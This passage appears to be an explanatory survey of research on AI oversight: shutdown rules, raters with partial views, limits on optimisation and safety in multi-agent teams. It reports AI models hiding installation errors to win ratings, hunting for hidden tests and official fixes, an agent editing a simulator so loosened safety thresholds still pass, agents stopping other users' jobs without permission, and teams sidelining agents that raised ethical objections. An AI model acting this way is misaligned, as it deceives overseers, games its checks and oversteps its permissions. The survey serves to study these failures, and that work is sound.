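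A rule of this kind loses value when the AI is right and the overseer is wrong. If an AI correctly puts its chance of success at 90%, having to ask someone who errs 30% of the time lowers the expected value from 0.8 to 0.6. But accepting shutdown is a weaker requirement than asking permission. The AI can work without approval until somebody tells it to stop, so it loses value only when somebody stops it by mistake. People can often correct such a mistake easily by restarting the system, while a harmful action may be irreversible.

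The rule still has to account for the toddler, so someone must specify who may use the switch. A designer can give particular people that authority in advance, which is safer than letting the AI judge the competence of whoever is trying to stop it. How well the rule protects others then depends on how well those people use their authority.

It is also hard to build the rule into an agent that maximises a goal, because an agent that is off usually can't achieve its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how Nate Soares and others tried in 2015 to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, the agent became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Developers can train a language model to comply with shutdown requests, but they would still need to test whether it does so in unfamiliar situations. Even so, a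 fixed rule seems the better choice for powerful systems, since people need an off switch most when an AI is confidently wrong.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Human judgement also shapes AI systems during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which is better. Developers fit a reward function to these answers, usually assuming that the raters are Boltzmann-rational, and then train the model to score highly on it. If raters see everything the model did, enough comparisons reveal how much better one course of action is than another.

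Raters often see much less than the agent they are judging, which may have read dozens of web pages and run hundreds of commands before it reports back. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters judge the work from an incomplete record and fill in the rest with their own beliefs. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can install a package normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it. Suppose the installation works nine times in ten. Success is worth 2, skipping 0 and a visible failure −1. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A successful installation always leaves a message in the log. When the log is empty, the rater thinks it 90% likely that the agent skipped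 the package and 10% likely that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −0.3.

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.30 |

Training on the rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better than the best policy would because the rater overestimates its performance more. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If the rater suspected a hidden failure more than a third of the time, showing errors would earn better ratings and the agent would learn to show them.

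More suspicion isn't always the answer, however. In another of their examples, the log stays empty after a successful installation and shows a message only after a failure. The agent can also produce a detailed log that proves success but is tedious to read. Keep the same numbers, and suppose that reading the long log after a success costs the rater 0.5. The results depend on how likely she thinks it is that an empty log means success:

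| What the agent does | Average true value | Value to a rater who thinks success 50% likely | Value to a rater who thinks success 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with a short log | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Installs with a long log | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Skips the package | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The agent learns to produce long logs when the rater is more sceptical and to skip the work when the rater is more trusting. No level of trust leads it to the best policy, because an empty log after skipping the work always looks at least as good to the rater as a short log that might contain an error.

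Lang and colleagues call the long logs overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating how well it did. They compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They proved that if the rater's record depends only on what happened, and training produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

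Lang and colleagues also cite evidence from real raters, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which people had a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The models in the study are now old, but raters are still short of time.

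A program can sometimes correct for what raters miss if it is given information about what they saw and what they believed about the parts they didn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the software examples. The correction led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Standard training had failed in all four. In the remaining version, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the program could not learn from any amount of feedback how differently the rater valued the two cases.

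Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated rater's, and they differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues mention a more practical option, which is to combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who inspect everything.

### How much communication agreement takes

If partial information causes these failures, people and AI systems could exchange more information until they agree. Computer scientist Aran Nayebi has studied how much this would take. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) sets out the approach, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives sharper results.

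In this model, N people and AI systems discuss M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective has D possible states of the world, each with a score between 0 and 1. The parties start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, on every objective, any two of them expect scores within a tolerance ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ.

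The model is generous in some ways. Everyone is honest, and for the main lower bound everyone has unlimited computing power. Even so, Nayebi proved that there are cases where any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles the communication needed, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound. For a class of methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the parties first work out a shared starting point, the bound also grows with D, the number of possible states. A situation with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion.

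Nayebi also gave a method by which ideal reasoners are sure to agree, after a number of messages of order:

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

For parties with limited computation, the guaranteed time grows exponentially with D. In one illustration, two parties discuss a single objective, start from shared beliefs and accept ε and δ of one half. Their conversation must also be almost indistinguishable, to an observer, from ideal reasoning. The number of steps then has about 19 trillion digits.

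That number is how long one method might take in the worst case, and a better method could be much faster. A firmer result is that if two parties disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, and they learn by drawing random samples, they need on the order of a million samples to find the disagreement.

Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", where an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. This is a plausible warning against expecting to cover every situation, but the proofs use specially constructed cases and don't show how often reward hacking will happen in a particular product. Ordinary tasks have more structure than those cases. A person and a coding agent may need to agree only on the best next step, which can take less communication than agreeing on the value of every outcome. The text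 the model learned from also contains much of what they would otherwise have to discuss.

The practical advice, which is more modest and more convincing, is to agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate checks on situations where a mistake would be dangerous. Accepting shutdown is a good candidate for the list because people who disagree about much else can agree on it. In follow-up work, Nayebi ranks such objectives strictly above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the off switch.

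### Automation bias

Concentrating review on dangerous cases helps only if reviewers notice what is wrong with them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test scans, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors receive bad advice in practice.

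This affects the off-switch game, where the overseer was equally likely to err on good and bad plans. If she instead tends to trust the AI, she might approve 99% of good plans but also 80% of bad ones. When 90% of plans are good, her decisions are right 91% of the time, but asking her yields an expected payoff of 0.811, only slightly more than the 0.8 from acting without asking her. An overseer who approved every plan without reading it would be right 90% of the time and add no value.

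An overseer's overall accuracy can be a poor measure of her usefulness. As the AI improves, an inattentive overseer appears more accurate but gets less practice at finding mistakes.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

AI also gives people more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer.

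The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the goal was announced. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes were larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

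The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. A reviewer who spent six hours a week on 12 changes had half an hour for each. With 24 changes, she has 15 minutes for each, unless she spends less time on her other work. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did.

Despite this, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted. This is good evidence that doubling output did not quickly fill the product with obviously broken code. It is weaker evidence about subtle faults, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and some problems may take longer to find if reviewers have less time to look.

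Reviewers can sometimes save time by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and get better at controlling what it shows.

A software company could measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting known ones in a test copy of its code, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted faults, the company knows that they miss about 80% of faults of that kind, even if it has reverted few changes. It can then give them fewer changes to read, or have them focus on the changes that could do the most damage.

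## Limiting how hard an AI system optimises

Reviewers and graders make mistakes, and an AI that searches hard for whatever scores well is likely to find those mistakes. A designer who can't make the scoring perfect can instead limit how hard the AI pursues a high score.

### Why a harder search finds more errors

Suppose an AI writes several drafts of a report, a grader scores them, and the user gets the draft with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner of ten drafts then has an average score of 2.18 but an average quality of 1.09. With 1,000 drafts, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. On average, half of the winning score is error, because the winner is usually a draft that the grader overrated.

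With errors like these, the score is misleading but a longer search still helps. Rare loopholes are more harmful. Suppose the grader is accurate, except that one draft in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a score of 10 and makes the draft worth −10 to the user. Such a draft wins whenever it turns up:

| Drafts compared | Chance that the winner uses the trick | Average true quality of the winner |
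|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.42 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.13 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. A large reward model stood in for people, so the researchers knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers against those. The true score rose at first and later fell, which they called over-optimisation. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula:

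true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d is a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They noted that bell-curve noise alone can't make the true score fall, so the reward models must have had other kinds of error too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in training methods that use no separate reward model.

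### An AI that stops at good enough

A satisficing AI would stop searching once it found a good enough option, as Simon's house seller does. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objected that building a maximiser, or turning into one, can be a good enough option. A maximiser is very effective at reaching a target, but it may keep optimising after reaching it.

A reader's comment on the essay describes an agent that wants an average of at least nine paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, which it can refuse to get ten instead. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. If it rewrites itself as a maximiser, it will refuse the nine and can expect an average of 9. It could also resolve in advance to refuse them, but then it is already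 planning as a maximiser would.

A designer could instead make paperclips beyond the ninth worthless to the agent. But the agent is still a maximiser, and it may put great effort into becoming slightly more certain that it has nine.

Armstrong's objection doesn't show that a satisficer will build a maximiser, because many other actions may also be good enough. But a threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes. The house seller takes the first acceptable offer to arrive, and none of the offers is dangerous, whereas an AI comparing millions of plans needs some other way to choose.

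### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation with a "quantilizer", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted default, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It keeps the actions with the highest expected scores that together make up a fraction q of the default's probability, then picks one at random, weighted by their default probabilities. If q is 1, it copies the default. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that has any probability under the default.

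Suppose actions can have hidden costs that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the default's:

1. Let D(a) be the default's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Actions below the top fraction get a probability of zero. The rest had a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. (An action on the boundary may get less.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
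2. Multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost, which is never negative, and add up over all actions. The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the default's expected cost divided by q.

With a q of 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01 if the default's is 0.001. For example, suppose the default chooses evenly between 1,000 actions, one of which causes a disaster with a harm of 1. If that action also has the highest score, a maximiser always takes it, while the quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions and takes it 1% of the time. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is the bad one.

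*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions has a hidden harm of 1,000 and another has a hidden benefit of 1,000. They cancel out, so the default looks harmless on average. If only the harmful one is in the top 100, the quantilizer loses an average of 10. Larger hidden effects would increase this loss without bound, so only copying the default is safe without the limit.

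The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, each with a 1% chance under the default, so that the default completes the plan once in a million tries. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with a q of 0.1, could complete it once in a thousand tries.

A trusted default distribution may be hard to find, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would rarely build a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the default. But programmers now routinely start AI agents, so building a maximiser might not be bizarre under a default based on their behaviour.

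Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using records of people playing them. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learners on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players only on the robot task, with q set to 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where quantilizers did not do especially well. These results support limiting optimisation, but give less reason to prefer a quantilizer to imitation.

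### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a different limit. They penalise the model for moving away from the one they started with, so training aims to maximise:

expected reward − (1/beta) × divergence from the starting model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best policy under this penalty:

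probability of an answer = starting model's probability × exp(beta × reward) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Papers on training often use "beta" for the size of the penalty, which is 1/beta here.) Ortega and Braun derived the same formula for choice with an information cost, and here the starting model is the default. A model that seldom gives short answers, even though they earn a higher reward, is like the commuter who usually takes the bus even though the train is better.

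Because the two cases share a formula, results about one can carry over to the other. For example, both a habit and a starting model affect the outcome more when beta is low. But the penalty represents a limit on thinking in the human case, whereas in training developers choose it to keep the model's language fluent and varied and its answers within the range where the reward model is fairly accurate. The shared formula doesn't show that the trained model is saving effort, has human biases or makes good use of its resources. Producing an answer may take just as much computation as before. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

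The penalty protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it limits an average instead of each action's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a one-in-a-million action at most ten times as likely, and its divergence from the default is at most 2.3. Another policy with a divergence below 2.3 could take that action 20% of the time.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the true score level off sooner, but didn't raise the score the model could reach at a given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

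Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the starting model produces an answer overrated by at least t with probability 1/t². A new policy could produce such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. For any large t, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, but its divergence from the starting model is about 0.08 when t is 1,000 and only 0.00015 when t is a million. The policy gains a large reward with almost no penalty, though its answers are no better on average.

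If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, so the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors may not have been common at the time. But they doubted that real errors are unrelated to quality. They also showed that choosing at random among answers above a very high threshold fails in the same way when errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer with a tiny q chooses this way, so its answers may then be no better than the default's, though its limit on expected cost still holds.

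Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identified a problem with using an imitator of people as the starting model. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do. Suppose it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that, after some unprecedented event, a person would start pursuing reward at any cost. A policy that always does so has a total divergence from the imitator of at most log 1,000, or 6.9, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty on this divergence and found signs of the problem, though they called the results bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but no practical version existed to test. A quantilizer with a learned default would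 have the same weakness.

### Models that game their graders

Reward models still have errors that a hard search can find. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the grader. On average, the models preferred the good answer only 68% to 84% of the time. When the other answer had been stripped of its hedges, one model preferred the good answer just 21% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better.

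Programs that check code can also have loopholes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave leading coding models problems in an environment with no way to get at the answers. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some looked through the computer's files for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

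Gui considers this a shortcut that models learned from training environments where answers did leak. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead attributes it to the combination of capable models and imperfect goals. In simple grid worlds, leading models scored well on the visible reward but worse on hidden safety goals, even though they hadn't been trained on those tasks. That finding doesn't rule out Gui's explanation, because behaviour learned in earlier training can carry over to new tasks.

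There is some direct evidence that training affects how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning, but treats the comparison as only suggestive because it covers a single family of models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the benchmark's tasks with no exploits, so a model doesn't have to cheat to do well on them. If Gui is right, closing the leaks in training environments may reduce cheating with less loss of capability than a general limit on optimisation would cause.

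### How much capability to give up

Suppose the scores of a default's actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its expected hidden cost is 0.001 in the same units. A quantilizer then has these results:

| q | Average score | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each step down multiplies the possible harm by ten, while the gain in score gets smaller. The step from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 0.7 to the score and up to 0.9 to the harm, so a cautious designer would stop at 0.01. In practice, the designer would have to estimate the default's hidden harm, which is difficult when disasters are rare.

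More human feedback makes it safe to optimise harder, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

square root of the smaller of log M and K

Developers should therefore raise K, the allowed divergence, only about as fast as log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The formula implies that the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M over that range, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. A formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for its exact form.

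*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more alarming case for limits, describing a failure that an incompetent agent would be unlikely to produce. In its example, an agent runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

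Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. There is also a proof that, at some limited level of optimisation, such an agent can do better than one that knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want, but the proof doesn't show how to find that level. The catastrophe result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about outcomes outside the same known group. Real preferences follow broader patterns, so a designer may need much less information than the theorem suggests.

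Limiting how hard an AI optimises often burdens some people to protect others. A power company that restricts its agent gives up some savings, but its customers suffer most from a blackout if the limit is too loose, so the company has a reason to choose a looser limit than they would want. Keeping a medical AI close to what doctors already do protects patients from strange treatments, but patients with no good treatment lose the chance of a new one. A tight limit makes most sense when the score the AI optimises is a poor guide to what people want and the harm would be irreversible. It makes much less sense for an AI searching for a mathematical proof, because a proof checker can reject almost any wrong answer, however hard the AI has searched.

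## Teams of AI agents as organisations

A designer who can't write a perfect reward function faces much the same problem as an employer writing a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that an ideal contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation and courts can't enforce terms that depend on things nobody can verify. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

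Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now there is a vase in its path. Its reward function doesn't mention vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks round it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Shared norms, backed by courts and other people's disapproval, fill the gap in her contract.

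Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the robot's problem. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, unless the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn in each situation. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need this ability.

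Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, and most would probably know to avoid the vase. But knowing a norm helps only if an agent notices that it applies and takes responsibility for acting on it. This is harder in an AI team, where several language-model agents with different roles work towards one goal and each may see only part of the job.

### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

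Some researchers hope that teams of AI agents will be more reliable than their members, as human institutions can be. *Artificial Organisations* describes a team that William Waites built to write documents. A writer drafts text from a set of sources. A fact-checker compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. A critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, so it must judge whether the text makes sense on its own. The software blocks access to the sources, so the restriction doesn't depend on the critic following instructions. The writer keeps revising until the score reaches 85.

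The team took on 474 tasks and completed 69%, at an average cost of $0.29. The fact-checker reviewed 733 documents and judged 52% to be fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. Quality rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, between the first and last drafts for the 98 tasks with complete scores.

These figures don't show that the team's structure made its writing more reliable, because Waites had no control group, such as a single agent doing the same tasks. The paper treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of real checking, but a fact-checker that tossed a coin would also reject about half. The critic that measured the improvement was part of the team, and revision stopped once the critic gave a high enough score. The last score would therefore tend to be higher than the first even if the scores were partly random. The 79%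 is also an average of percentage increases, which gives great weight to drafts with low first scores. For example, a rise from 28 to 92 counts as 229%.

In one impossible task, the writer had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a partly failed search that listed titles, authors and snippets. The first draft invented some themes, and the fact-checker rejected it. The second said that the source didn't suit the task and asked for clarification, but the fact-checker rejected that too. The third listed the papers and scored 28. The fourth refused to invent a summary, offered four alternatives and scored 85. The feedback seems to have moved the writer from inventing themes to honestly refusing, although the fact-checker also rejected the second draft, which was honest.

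Having several checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, compared with 20% when they always miss the same ones. Waites's agents all ran on Claude 4.5 models, so they probably shared some blind spots. Giving them different information is a sensible way to make their mistakes less alike, though the study didn't measure whether it worked.

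### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. Ten involved writing a consulting proposal, each based on a case where a US regulator had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and the lender in the real case had pursued them through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks involved writing software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

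Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than a single Opus 4.1 agent did, but their work was less consistent with the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Another model graded the consulting proposals against these principles on a seven-point scale, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

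A model might rate a proposal highly for its cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers with no special expertise in ethics, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's, but they too rated single agents much higher than teams.

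The transcripts suggest how it arose. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Other agents ignored those who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved this one without comment. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 variants.

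A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap on some tasks. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap stayed the same.

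Shen and colleagues found no such gap in two GPT models, but this is weak evidence that GPT teams are safer. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini often couldn't follow the instructions for working in a team, such as sending emails in the right format. Anthropic's principles may also be the wrong standard for another company's models, although a grader based on OpenAI's published specification gave similar results and differed in only some scenarios.

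### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to act in an emergency when they think someone else could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of people who believed that they alone could hear someone having a seizure reported it before the victim was cut off. Among those who believed that four others could hear it too, 31% did.

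*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also explains the behaviour of AI teams. In the paper's version of the sepsis task, agents write a program that decides whom to treat. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient, which is impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. To stay within budget, it could treat only 14 and would miss at least half of the cases.

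The researchers compared how single agents and teams resolved this conflict. In each team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder, who couldn't message the others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

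On a news recommendation task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, losing 3 points while the others lost between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task. The large sepsis gaps also show that newer models haven't solved the problem, even though Opus 4.5 had nearly closed the gap in Shen and colleagues' version, where the teams worked differently.

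To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. The model recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

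This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, though a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. The explanation is less convincing on the news task, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Each coder's behaviour can be reasonable, since a developer wouldn't want an agent with one small assignment to rewrite everyone else's code. But if all eight coders keep to their assignments and the manager only hands out work, nobody is responsible for the patients the finished program misses.

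### Which fixes worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to get teams to make the same choices as a single agent. On the sepsis task, reviews by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager all failed, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

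In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for making the finished program safe and could change any file to do so. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task and came within a few points of them on the news task, except for teams using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

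The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a safety lead tested the program and fixed problems more often, and this accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. The specification hardly affected how often teams tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably made coders more cautious about their own parts. Either change alone gave less consistent results.

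The researchers measured success by how closely a team matched a single agent, but the single agent may not have struck the right balance between cost and safety. A hospital might want a different balance. The comparison is still useful because developers mostly test models alone and need to know whether the results will hold in a team.

Agents have also failed to stop each other outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack by a swarm of AI agents that used a message board to share ways of breaking into systems. There is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the swarm.

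### Agents that serve different people

The teams in these experiments had a common goal, but agents increasingly have to share resources with agents that work for someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with groups in which each user had their own agent. It used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and the groups did worse overall than the coordinator in every setting.

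In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, and the separate agents achieved 30%. In larger groups, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Adding a lead with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first raised the results above the coordinator's in groups of 4 and 8.

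The total value doesn't capture everything that matters to users, however. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, but the affected users would have had good reason to complain.

Having a lead agent didn't help when agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip together. In each scenario, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The request was almost always in the messages sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that Opus 5 agents had got wrong. The agents honoured the request in 46% of plain reruns, 47% when only a lead could check out, and 73% when checkout was blocked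 until the agent had read its messages.

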